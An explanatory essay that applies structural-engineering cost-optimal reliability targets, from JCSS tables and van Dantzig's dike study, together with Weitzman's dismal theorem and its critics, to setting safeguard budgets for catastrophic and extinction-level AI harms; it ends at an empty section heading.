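# Do cost-optimal reliability targets work for catastrophic AI harms?

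## How structural codes set a cost-optimal failure probability

A structural code is a set of rules, often with the force of law, for how strong engineers must make buildings, bridges, dikes and other load-bearing works. A structure that follows the code can still collapse, because wind, snow, crowds and floodwater vary from year to year, steel and concrete vary from batch to batch, and on rare occasions a heavy load falls on a weak structure. Code writers therefore have to decide how small the chance of collapse should be, and they accept a higher chance for a barn than for a hospital.

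One way to set a target failure probability is to compare the cost of extra strength with the loss it is expected to prevent by making collapse less likely, including loss of life. Each additional dollar spent on strength prevents less expected loss than the one before, so at some point one more dollar saves just one dollar of expected loss. The failure probability at that point is the cost-optimal target. After the flood of 1953, Dutch mathematicians used this calculation to find the best height for sea dikes. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body that develops reliability methods for code writers, later used a more elaborate version to produce a table of targets for structures in general.

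Companies, legislators and researchers now propose similar limits for artificial intelligence (AI), where the failure might be a mass-casualty attack or the loss of control over a powerful system. The structural method is attractive here because it would turn an argument about how safe is safe enough into a calculation. That calculation depends on assumptions that engineers seldom need to state, because they mostly hold for ordinary buildings.

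### Failure probability, reliability index and consequence class

In structural engineering, failure means that the load equals or exceeds the resistance. Engineers apply this definition separately to each way a structure might give out, such as a beam bending too far, a column buckling, or soil sliding under a foundation. The failure probability, P, is the chance that this happens in a stated period, usually a year. Engineers compute it by treating resistance and load as random quantities with known spreads.

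For most structures, P lies between one in a thousand and one in a million a year, and engineers find it easier to express such small probabilities as a reliability index, β. This is the number of standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution at which the probability of a lower value equals P. Roubos, Steenbergen and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-based target reliability indices for quay walls*, write it as β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A β of 3.1 corresponds to a P of about 1 in 1,000, and a β of 4.7 to about 1 in a million. A higher β means a safer structure, and in this range each tenfold cut in P raises β by about 0.5 to 0.6.

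Comparing reliability targets requires knowing the period each one covers. For an office building, the European standard EN 1990 sets a target β of 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over fifty years. The two targets are equivalent, because a chance of failure of a little over one in a million a year adds up to about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years. Adding up yearly chances this way works only if the load varies independently from year to year, as wind does. Roubos and colleagues point out that a quay wall standing on misjudged soil is weak every year, and that many dams fail when the reservoir first fills, because that is when unforeseen soil conditions appear.

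A consequence class groups structures whose failure would be about equally severe. EN 1990 has three classes. The lowest covers agricultural buildings that people do not normally enter, such as storage sheds and greenhouses, the middle covers homes and offices, and the highest covers grandstands and concert halls. The target reliability for a class is the highest failure probability, or lowest β, that the code accepts. EN 1990's one-year targets are β = 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2, from the lowest class to the highest.

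### The JCSS target table

*Target Reliability*, a chapter of the JCSS model code, gives one-year targets for collapse that depend on both how bad failure would be and how expensive it is to make the structure safer.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | β 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
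| Normal | β 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | β 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | β 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | β 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

JCSS marks the middle cell, β 4.2, as the most common design situation, and calls all nine values tentative.

An engineer places a structure on the consequence axis by adding the direct cost of failure to the construction cost and dividing the sum by the construction cost. JCSS calls this ratio ρ. JCSS classes the consequences as minor when ρ is below about 2 (for example, silos, masts and farm structures), moderate between 2 and 5 (offices, factories, apartment blocks), and large between 5 and 10 (main bridges, theatres, hospitals, high-rise buildings). If ρ is above 10 and the loss is also large in absolute terms, JCSS calls for a full cost-benefit analysis instead of the table. A member that would snap without warning also needs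 a higher β than one that sags first and gives people time to get out.

The cost axis depends mostly on how uncertain the loads and strengths are. The normal row is for loads and resistances that scatter by 10% to 30% around their means. If both scatter by less than 10%, a little extra material makes the structure much more reliable, so JCSS moves it to a stricter class. If the scatter exceeds 40%, as with earthquakes, JCSS moves it to a less strict one. Existing structures usually get a lower target than new ones, since strengthening a standing building costs far more than adding steel to a design. The β for a structure meant to last less than about ten years can also be lower by half a class or a whole one.

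Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, notes that regional and national codes mostly do not account explicitly for the cost of safety, although it may enter indirectly when a code treats existing structures more leniently than new ones. Roubos and colleagues add that code writers often choose β by calibration, working out the reliability that older design rules delivered and keeping it. So the cost optimum is the stated basis of the JCSS table, but many codes set their targets in other ways. The targets are still similar. EN 1990 sets β at 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2, while the JCSS row for the lowest cost of safety has 4.2, 4.4 and 4.7.

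### Deriving the optimum

The full calculation behind the table needs probability distributions for load and resistance, but a simpler version with the same structure fits in a few lines.

Let x be the money a builder spends on extra safety, beyond the cheapest design that would stand up. Suppose that each further sum k divides the failure probability by e, about 2.7:

P = P0 · exp(−x/k)

P0 is the failure probability with no extra spending. Halving P costs about 0.7k, and dividing it by ten costs about 2.3k, no matter how small P already is.

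On the other side of the ledger is the failure cost H, the total loss if the structure fails. The expected loss each year is H·P. To compare a yearly loss with a sum spent once, one discounts the whole future stream of losses to the present, and a constant yearly amount that goes on for ever has a present value of that amount divided by the discount rate. The total to minimise is therefore

C(x) = x + H·P/r

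The rate r is the sum of the interest rate γ and the rate ω at which structures become obsolete. Interest matters because money not spent on strength could earn a return elsewhere. Obsolescence matters because owners replace buildings that no longer meet their needs, and they pay for extra strength again each time. The present value of all spending on extra strength is x·(1 + ω/γ), and the present value of the losses is H·P/γ. Dividing their sum by the constant (1 + ω/γ) gives x + H·P/r, which has the same minimum point.

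Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

1 − H·P/(k·r) = 0

and so

P* = k·r/H

The cost-optimal target is P* = k·r/H. It minimizes C because the second derivative of C is positive everywhere. Reaching it requires extra spending of x* = k·ln(P0/P*). If P0 is already below P*, the best extra spending is zero.

For a hypothetical building, k is 1% of the construction cost, a failure would cost five times the construction cost, and r is 5%. Then P* = 0.01 × 0.05 / 5, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The cheapest design has a failure probability of 1 in 100 a year. The table below gives all amounts as percentages of construction cost.

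| Extra spending on safety | Failure probability per year | Present value of expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 6.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 9.2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 9.2 |

The total cost is lowest at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. It more than doubles at 1 in 1,000 and rises by a quarter at 1 in 100,000. With ρ equal to 6, the building falls in the large-consequence column of the JCSS table, which gives a target β of 3.7, or about 1 in 10,000, for structures that are expensive to make safer. The agreement is reassuring as to order of magnitude, but the three inputs are round numbers picked for easy arithmetic.

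At the optimum, the present value of the remaining expected losses is k, regardless of H. The expected yearly loss is H·P* = k·r, so if H doubles, the builder should halve P, which keeps this loss the same.

### The calculation in use: dikes and buildings

The formula is older than the JCSS table. After the flood of February 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government set up a commission to prevent another. The mathematician David van Dantzig and his colleagues at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam studied dike height for the commission. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) had unusually good grounds for the exponential. Records of high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 fell very close to a straight line on logarithmic paper, so each equal increase in dike height divided the chance of a flood exceeding the dike by the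 same factor. The cost of raising the dikes was approximately linear over the relevant range.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* works through the commission's numbers for South Holland. Raising the dikes cost 40.1 million guilders a metre on top of a fixed start-up cost, and each 0.33 metres of added height divided the flood probability by e, so k was about 13.2 million guilders. The damage from a flood was 24.2 billion guilders, and r was 1.5%, the interest rate less the growth rate of national wealth. The optimum is a flood probability of 8 in a million a year, with a dike 5.83 metres high. The existing dikes were 3.25 metres high, which by the same equation gives a flood probability of about 1 in 50 a year. In this first large application, the calculation was one input into a political decision, and later political discussions settled on a design water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance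 of being exceeded in a year, about twelve times laxer than the optimum.

Van Dantzig's solution returns the Dutch dikes to one fixed flood probability after each round of heightening. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) corrected this: when economic growth increases the wealth behind the dikes, the expected yearly loss should be kept within a constant range instead. This also follows from H·P* = k·r, since P* must fall as H rises.

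The standard reference for buildings is a 2000 paper on optimisation as the basis of code making by Rüdiger Rackwitz, a structural engineer at the Technical University of Munich. *Effect of Decision Parameter Efficiency on Target Reliability* (Way, de Koker and Viljoen, 2022) restates its cost function. Resistance and load are both random, the builder chooses the average resistance, and the total cost includes construction, replacement when the building becomes obsolete, and failure. The 2022 paper assumes an interest rate of 3.5% and an obsolescence rate of 2%, which makes r 5.5%. It sets the cost of safety at 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of the base construction cost per unit of added resistance, which correspond to the three rows of the JCSS table.

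In Way and colleagues' model, k is nearly constant. With their spreads of 30% for both load and resistance, k (the cost of the next e-fold cut in P) rises by only about a third between β 3 and β 4.7, while P falls about a thousandfold. The simple formula therefore predicts the pattern of the JCSS table fairly well. It makes P* proportional to k, and the cost of safety differs by a factor of 100 between Way and colleagues' top and bottom rows. The failure probability in every column of the table also falls by a factor of 100 from top to bottom. The match is looser along the rows. Way and colleagues set the cost of failure at 1, 3.5 and 7.5 times construction cost for minor, moderate and large consequences, a 7.5-fold range, while the table's probabilities fall by a factor of 10 or 20.

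In the 2025 course notes *Target Reliability II*, Jochen Köhler of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology graphs the same relation, plotting the optimal β against the logarithm of (rebuilding cost + H) / (marginal cost of safety × (γ + ω)). Taking logarithms of P* = k·r/H gives the same ratio in this section's symbols, ln(1/P*) = ln(H/(k·r)). Code writers can use crude classes because, with the logarithm, a tenfold change in H moves β by about half a point.

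It also explains why van Dantzig could work with inputs he called doubtful. An error of a factor of ten in the flood damage changes the optimal probability by a factor of ten, but it changes the spending by only 2.3k, at least as long as each further e-fold cut in P costs about the same. For South Holland, 2.3k was 30 million guilders, or about three quarters of a metre of dike. To allow for the doubt, van Dantzig took the most unfavourable realistic value of every constant, which led to a dike of 6.73 metres. He then judged that combination too pessimistic and recommended about 6 metres as safe enough.

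Errors in k can be large too. Way and colleagues compared the generic calculation with specific structural members. For a concrete beam in bending, adding steel raises the resistance in proportion, and the generic optimum was right. Thickening a column against buckling is much more effective, because resistance grows with the fourth power of the diameter. For columns, the generic optimum set β too low by up to 0.7. At a generic β of 3.5, an error of 0.7 makes the failure probability about seventeen times too high.

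### Whose costs, and what a death costs

Rackwitz later worked an example that treats the owner of a structure and the public separately, in *Risk Control and Optimization for Structural Facilities* (2003). The structure has a base cost of $1 million and faces random shocks such as storms, about one a year. A failure destroys it and does $3 million of other damage, and with 100 people at risk he adds $5.8 million for deaths. The public discounts at 1.85% and the owner at 5%. The last column below uses P* = k·r/H, where H includes the rebuilding cost and k, around $6,000, comes from the slope of his cost and probability curves at each optimum.

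| Who decides | Failure cost H | r | Rackwitz's optimum, per year | k·r/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | $9.9 million | 1.85% | 1.2 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| The owner, counting deaths | $9.9 million | 5% | 3.2 in 100,000 | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| The owner, ignoring deaths | $4.1 million | 5% | 7.1 in 100,000 | 7.1 in 100,000 |

The agreement shows that the short formula keeps the important parts of the long one, but it isn't independent confirmation, because k comes from Rackwitz's own curves. An owner who ignores deaths accepts a failure rate about six times the public's. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that gap comes from leaving out the deaths and the rest from the owner's higher interest rate.

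The public's optimum depends heavily on the $5.8 million assumed for deaths. Rackwitz expects a tenth of the 100 people to die in a failure and values each death at the lost earnings, about $580,000. In the same paper he estimates the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will spend to prevent one expected death, at about $3.3 million for several rich countries, but he uses that figure only to set the minimum acceptable safety. Using it in H instead would cut the public's optimal failure probability by a factor of four, to about 3 in a million, and economists and ethicists disagree about which value to use. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, warn that the JCSS targets, which come from monetary optimisation, do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. The international standard ISO 2394 now pairs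 these targets with minimum levels.

### The premises

The derivation goes through only if five things are true.

1. The failure cost H is finite, and someone can estimate it at least roughly, in one unit. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* makes the unit explicit: all damage goes into money. Since P* is inversely proportional to H, an H without limit would push P* to zero and the recommended spending up without end. For buildings the premise is easy to grant. A collapsed theatre costs a few times what it cost to build, and the whole JCSS scale runs only to a ratio of ten.

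2. One decision-maker weighs all the costs, and that decision-maker is society. Köhler says as much of code writing: the code guards the interest of society. A private owner would reach a different optimum with the same formula, as Rackwitz's example shows. The interest rate is part of this premise. If r went to zero, so would P*, and Rackwitz concludes that the rate must be distinctly above zero for the calculation to have an attainable answer.

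3. Engineers can calculate P, and they know how P responds to spending. This does not require that the calculated figure match the frequency of collapse. JCSS treats its probabilities as degrees of belief, at best good estimates of frequencies, and its targets leave out failures from human error. Engineers speak of a notional probability, a calculated figure for comparing one design with another. Even so, the figures can mislead. Dutch river dikes with a design water level of 1 in 1,250 a year often turned out, when engineers later examined how soil fails under a dike, to have a flood probability nearer 1 in 100. There is also a gap between a target and what a code delivers. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, ran 810 typical design cases through the European rules. On the strictest of the three available load formulas the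 average fifty-year β was 3.74 against a target of 3.8, but single cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which is a range from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. Nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result, and engineers seem content with the outcome. Their record of ordinary buildings that stay up does much of the work that the calculation alone could not.

4. Someone rebuilds after a failure. JCSS takes systematic rebuilding or repair to be the only reasonable policy for almost all engineering works, and van Dantzig assumed that broken dikes would be whole again by the next year. Rebuilding is what turns the risk into a steady yearly loss H·P that one can discount like any other bill. Rackwitz also writes out the case in which the owner abandons the structure, as with the booster of a space rocket. In that case a failure costs H plus all the benefit that the structure would have gone on to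 yield.

5. The rule binds every builder. Köhler describes code writing as a game between the code writer and chance. The code writer picks β, chance picks the structure that someone needs, a designer finds dimensions that meet the chosen β, and chance then decides the loads. The designer makes no strategic move. Nobody in the game can win a contract by building below the target, since the code applies to every bidder, and so the cost of safety is only the cost of materials and labour.

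### The same quantities for an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Applying the method to one requires defining a failure as precisely as an engineer defines the buckling of a column. For example, the failure might be that, within a year, someone kills more than a thousand people with a weapon they could not have made without the model's help. A model can fail in many such ways, as a building can. JCSS asks for higher reliability where several failure modes matter equally, and the same would apply to a model.

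The failure cost H is the total loss from that event, with deaths converted to money. United States agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so an event with 100,000 deaths has an H of at least $1 trillion. P is the yearly probability of the event with the developer's safeguards in place. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model, such as limiting who may use it, monitoring what they do, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The safety cost k is the cost of the extra safeguards needed to divide P by e. It includes salaries, computing, and the revenue a developer gives up by refusing some requests or releasing a model later.

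The closest AI counterpart to a consequence class is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards. An architect knows a hospital's class before designing it because the class follows from the building's purpose, but a developer finds out whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, often after paying for most of the training.

The rate r also differs for AI. Buildings become obsolete at perhaps 2% a year, but a developer may replace a frontier model within a year or so, which puts the obsolescence rate near 100%. If each new model needs its safeguards built from scratch, r is about 1 instead of 0.05. With invented values of $100 million for k and $1 trillion for H, the optimal failure probability is 5 in a million a year at an r of 0.05 and 1 in 10,000 at an r of 1. Safeguards that carry over from one model to the next would lower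 r and bring the optimal probability back towards 5 in a million.

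## Failure costs with no known upper limit

JCSS replaces its table of targets with a full cost-benefit analysis when the ratio of construction plus failure costs to construction costs exceeds 10 and the loss is also large in absolute terms. That analysis may show that the structure should not be built. Frontier models can easily meet both conditions. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and each death is valued at $10 million, a failure that kills 1,000 people gives a ratio of 11, and one that kills 100,000 gives a ratio of about 1,000.

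Catastrophic losses can be called unlimited in four different senses. The loss may be enormous but still have a ceiling, as the death of everyone now alive does. Its size may be unknown across many orders of magnitude. Its expected value may be infinite even though every possible outcome is finite. Or it may be a loss that, in some people's view, cannot be priced. The cost-optimal method gives no answer when the expected loss is infinite, and it lacks its main input when the loss has no price. It can handle a very large loss or one of unknown size, but the answer then depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls as safety spending rises.

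### A very large loss with a ceiling

Suppose the cost-optimal target for a $1 billion loss is 1 in 10,000 a year. Since P* = k·r/H, this fixes k·r at $100,000. If the loss is instead the death of everyone alive, eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion ($8 × 10^16), 80 million times the original loss. (This leaves out people not yet born, and anyone modeling the economics of AI extinction has to decide whether to count them.) The target falls by the same factor, to 1 in 800 billion a year, or roughly 1 in 10^12. That is a β of 7.0, far above 4.7, the highest value in the JCSS table.

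Optimal spending rises by k·ln(80,000,000), or only about 18 times k. If r is 5%, k is $2 million and the increase is $36 million. A builder who starts from a failure probability of 1 in 100 would spend $9 million to guard against the $1 billion loss and $46 million against the death of everyone.

Both results follow from the assumption that each additional k spent divides the failure probability by e. The target is inversely proportional to H, but spending about 18 times k is enough to divide P by 80 million. For the same reason, the dollar value placed on a life affects the target more than the budget. Valuing each life at $1 million instead of $10 million makes the target ten times laxer but saves only $4.6 million.

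Safety probably does not stay this cheap. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 800 billion takes 23 successive cuts by a factor of e, all at the same cost. The South Holland dikes needed about eight such cuts to get from their existing flood probability to the optimum, and van Dantzig had fifty years of tide records to support the exponential relationship. The assumption has limits even in structural engineering, where JCSS relaxes its targets for very uncertain loads and strengths because the extra cost of high reliability becomes prohibitive.

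The budget is very different under the less generous assumption that halving the failure probability requires roughly doubling total safety spending, so that P = P0·a/(a + x), where a is a constant sum. Minimising x + H·P/r then gives a + x = √(H·P0·a/r), so the budget grows with the square root of the loss. In the table below, a is $20,000, which makes the target for a $1 billion loss 1 in 10,000 under both assumptions.

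| Loss H | Target if each k divides P by e | Spending | Target if doubling the spending halves P | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $9 million | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | $23 million | 1 in 320,000 | $63 million |
| $80 quadrillion | 1 in 800 billion | $46 million | 1 in 90 million | $18 billion |

For the largest loss, the slower returns make the target about 9,000 times laxer and the budget about 400 times bigger.

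Part of the risk may also be irreducible, however much is spent on safeguards. If that part is 1 in a million a year and the rest falls exponentially with spending, the builder should still spend $46 million, since spending more would reduce the risk very little. But the remaining expected loss is $80 billion a year, with a present value of $1.6 trillion. Whether to build at all then matters far more than how much to spend on safeguards, and it depends on whether the benefits exceed $1.6 trillion. JCSS's advice for extreme consequences fits this situation well. With exponential returns and no irreducible part, the calculation would almost never rule out building.

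### A loss of unknown size

For many AI failures, nobody knows whether the loss would be $1 billion or a million times that. The method can still give an answer, because minimising expected cost requires only the average of H, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. But the average may be much higher than a typical guess. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be any of the eight powers of ten from $1 billion to $10 quadrillion. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about $3 trillion. The average is $1.4 quadrillion, more than 400 times as much, and nine tenths of it comes from the largest figure.

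With k still at $2 million, a planner who used the middle of the range would save about $12 million on safety but add nearly $900 million in expected losses. Overestimating the average by the same factor would waste about $12 million on safety and reduce expected losses by about $2 million. So overestimating an uncertain loss is much cheaper than underestimating it, at least if returns are exponential. This supports van Dantzig's practice of starting from the most unfavourable realistic values.

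Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a test for whether extreme events dominate a policy calculation, using a building code as an example. A planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening in a year might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis, including earthquakes with annual chances down to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance approaches a limit, the rare earthquakes matter but the planner can still find a best policy. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance grows without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy, and he calls this strong tail dominance.

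In the example with eight possible losses, adding a ninth, ten times as large as the eighth, would raise the average about ninefold. This would add only about 2.2k to the budget under exponential returns, but would triple it if halving P requires doubling the spending. The calculation gives a fixed budget only because someone chose where to end the list of losses.

### The dismal theorem

If the list of possible losses never ends, the average loss can be infinite. Suppose that a failure costs $1 billion with a probability of 1/2, $2 billion with a probability of 1/4, $4 billion with a probability of 1/8, and so on forever. Every possible loss is finite, but each one adds half a billion dollars to the average. There is then no optimum, rather than an optimum at P* = 0, because the total expected cost is infinite at every affordable level of spending. The method can therefore no longer rank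 a careful design above a careless one.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that ordinary statistical reasoning can lead to failure costs with no known upper limit. In his model, society consumes one unit today and an uncertain amount about two centuries from now, after climate damage. He asks how much society should give up today to be sure of having a little more then. His answer, which he named the dismal theorem, rests on three premises.

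1. Nobody knows the spread. The growth of consumption between now and then is random, and people have to estimate how widely it varies from a finite number of observations. Weitzman compares the unknown spread to the sensitivity of the climate to greenhouse gases.

2. The resulting distribution has a fat tail. If growth followed a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of a collapse would shrink faster than exponentially with its size. Someone who does not know the spread has to average over all the spreads that the data allow, including very wide ones. With the starting assumptions that Weitzman uses, which favour no particular scale, this average is a different curve, called Student's t, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the size. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin.

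3. Utility, the measure of how well off people are, falls without limit. Weitzman uses the standard function C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is above 1, utility goes to minus infinity as consumption goes to zero. Strictly, the theorem needs only a weaker condition, which is that an extra unit of consumption becomes worth more and more without limit as people get poorer.

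Weitzman measures consumption on a logarithmic scale. As a collapse in consumption deepens on that scale, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability of the collapse falls only as a power of its depth. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption is infinite.

Weitzman does not think anyone would pay an infinite amount. He adds a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies, and derives it from a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. λ is like the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilisation. The theorem then becomes a statement about sensitivity to λ, because the value of the certain unit rises without limit as λ does. In his worked example, where η is 2, λ is 1,000 times consumption and the probability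 of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove that risk. The same equations give 33% if λ is 100 times consumption, a value roughly supported by studies of individual lives, and 98% if λ is 10,000 times consumption. These figures are the most society would pay to remove the risk, and what it should spend also depends on the cost of safeguards.

The theorem does not apply where prior knowledge limits the damage. A collapsing theatre, for example, can destroy only a tiny part of what a society owns. Weitzman wanted people to judge harder cases one at a time, by how far data and prior knowledge narrow the tail. He worried less about asteroids than about climate change, partly because astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. He also estimated that a climate cataclysm over two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as a large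 asteroid impact. He included "runaway computer systems" in his short list of comparable catastrophic risks, but judged them less critical than climate change on little more than intuition. By his criterion, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is little data and no known principle that would cap the damage short of extinction.

### Nordhaus's asteroid and Weitzman's reply

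Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He made the case again in his 2010 draft, using the example of a minute chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth and a way to deflect it for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity, society should pay even if the chance is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because societies tolerate a tiny risk of ruin when removing it is ruinously expensive. He proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. A ceiling on the loss does remove the absurdity. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, deflecting the asteroid is worth $10 trillion only if the chance of impact is above 1 in 8,000.

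Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, the value of the certain unit is infinite only if η is at least one more than the tail exponent, which is lower for fatter tails. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. If the exponent is roughly 3, η would have to be at least 4, but Weitzman's preferred value is 2. The philosopher Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, objects that this use of history assumes future catastrophes will resemble recorded ones. The objection is stronger for AI, because countries that survived their disasters provide little evidence about a disaster that nobody survives.

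Weitzman had answered the 2009 paper within months, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would really pay 100% of output, so something must thin or cut off the tail, perhaps a limit like the value of a statistical life. But the result of the analysis then depends on exactly how the tail is thinned, and economists have little evidence about that. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models use the utility function that Nordhaus was criticising for its extreme results. Weitzman recommended that economists keep doing cost-benefit analysis with many assumptions about extremes, respect any conclusion that holds under all of them, and tell policymakers when none does.

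The 2010 draft makes a further point that matters more for setting targets. The dismal theorem contains no policy. If nothing could prevent the very worst impacts, they would have no bearing on what to do, however bad they were. The economist Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, works out what happens when spending changes the shape of the tail:

- If the tail is thin enough at every level of spending, an optimum exists.
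- If the tail becomes thin enough only above some level of spending, the optimum lies above that level.
- If no amount of spending makes it thin enough, there is no optimum short of giving up all present consumption.

Millner thinks nobody can rule out an infinite expected welfare loss from climate change. If damage grows with the square of warming, and the probability density of extreme warming falls with the square of warming, then the expected loss is infinite whenever η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is above 1.5.

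Millner's result implies that if the average cost of an AI failure is infinite, safeguards that make failure less likely can't make that average finite, because dividing P by e leaves it infinite. Only safeguards that limit the size of the harm can do that, so if the tail really is that fat, a developer should put these in place first and use the cost optimum only afterwards.

### What a ceiling restores

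The simplest way to get an optimum back is to assume a finite limit on how bad any outcome can be. Millner traces this idea to the mathematician Karl Menger, who showed in 1934 that an expected-utility maximiser can rank every possible gamble only if utility is bounded. He also cites a later result by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, that if utility is bounded and one policy ranks clearly above another, changing what happens in sufficiently rare events cannot reverse the ranking. Millner concludes that bounding utility entirely removes the problem posed by the dismal theorem when the aim is to choose between policies.

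This goes too far. Chichilnisky's result guarantees that some such probability exists, but not that it is larger than the probability of the catastrophe in question. Utility is also bounded in Weitzman's worked example, where a 0.5% chance was still worth 83% of consumption. The choice of bound can matter a lot too. In Millner's own calculations with one smooth bounded utility function, the value of the certain unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as the parameter that sets the bound goes from 0.001 to 1. Above 1, the value is fairly stable.

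Even if each person's utility is bounded, the total for society may not be. Millner gives an example in which the total is unbounded because a vanishingly small share of the population is extremely averse to risk. The example assumes that there is no limit on how risk-averse a person can be, which is hard to believe, but it shows that surveys of what typical people would pay cannot settle whether the total is bounded.

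A cost-optimal target needs an upper limit, in money, on the cost of failure. The obvious candidate is the value of a statistical life times the number of people alive, which gave the $80 quadrillion above. Frank doubts that this multiplication is legitimate. Economists often infer the value of a statistical life from surveys or from how people behave when they face risks of death. It is unclear whether this behaviour should set the price of a life, or whether a civilisation is worth only the sum of the lives in it. Frank thinks any limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but a plausible one is still better than none.

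The returns to spending determine how much this arbitrariness matters. If two analysts choose ceilings a thousand times apart, and the ceiling dominates the average, their targets differ by a factor of a thousand. With exponential returns, their budgets differ by 7k, or $14 million with the earlier numbers, and they can probably agree on what to do. If halving P instead requires doubling the spending, one budget is about 32 times the other, and Weitzman's complaint that the answer depends on an obscure bound applies to the budget as well as the target.

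### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A related objection, that tiny probabilities of vast losses come to dominate every decision, is correct if the loss is infinite. Any probability above zero is then enough, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough catastrophe, however far-fetched, could claim most of the budget. With a ceiling of $80 quadrillion, a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10^18 a year has an expected cost of eight cents a year, which is too small to affect decisions.

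The ceiling is less helpful for scenarios that are merely very unlikely. At 1 in a trillion a year, the expected cost is $80,000 a year, and at 1 in a million it is $80 billion. For an event that has never happened, there may be no evidence to distinguish these probabilities, so the decision depends on a number that is largely a guess.

Weitzman rejects treating every probability below some threshold as zero, because a small and imprecise probability is still not zero and he considers the usual thresholds arbitrary. In his model, people should worry more about the tail the less they know about it. Frank considers the opposite danger, which he calls a "mitigation catastrophe", in which society pays an arbitrarily large amount to prevent risks that turn out to be extremely improbable. He argues that people's willingness to pay for a lower risk of death is limited, and rightly so, since the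 money could reduce other risks or pay for other worthwhile things.

Frank's reply works well against unlimited spending, because a society that spends everything on stopping asteroids has nothing left for pandemics. It is less useful against a single large claim, such as a request for $10 billion a year to remove a supposed 1 in a million chance of extinction. By the numbers above, that is a bargain. To reject it, one has to dispute either the probability or the claim that the money would remove the risk.

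### Losses that some hold cannot be priced

Some people object to pricing the harm at all. Frank cites the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Daniel Steel for the view that cost-benefit analysis fails because some values have no common measure, but he sets the objection aside and treats the analysis as one tool among several. JCSS concedes part of the point in its chapter on target reliability, which says that optimisation is mainly possible when economic losses dominate over loss of life, injuries and cultural losses. JCSS adds that the optimal level becomes controversial when the expected loss of life is important.

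JCSS describes a way around the difficulty of pricing a life directly. Engineers calculate how much a design costs per life saved and compare this with similar systems. If a failure kills N people, the cost of saving one more expected life is k·r/(N·P), with future deaths discounted like money. Setting this equal to a chosen value of life gives the cost-optimal target again, with H equal to N times that value. The method therefore still uses a price for life, taken from what society already accepts elsewhere.

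If k·r is $100,000 and a failure that would kill 8 billion people has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, saving one more expected life costs $12.50. Someone who refuses to say what a life is worth can still agree that this is worth paying. But when further safety is expensive, the refusal leaves the cost optimum with no point at which to stop spending. Someone who holds this view needs a stopping point that isn't based on a price, such as a fixed ceiling on the failure probability.

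## Cost-benefit estimates for human extinction caused by AI

Some economists estimate the monetary cost of human extinction using the value of a statistical life, which regulators already apply to road safety and air pollution. They use it to address two easily confused questions, how much to spend on safeguards if somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, and whether to build it at all. The structural formula applies only to the first question, because a code writer assumes that the theatre or the dike is worth having.

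### How much to spend on safeguards

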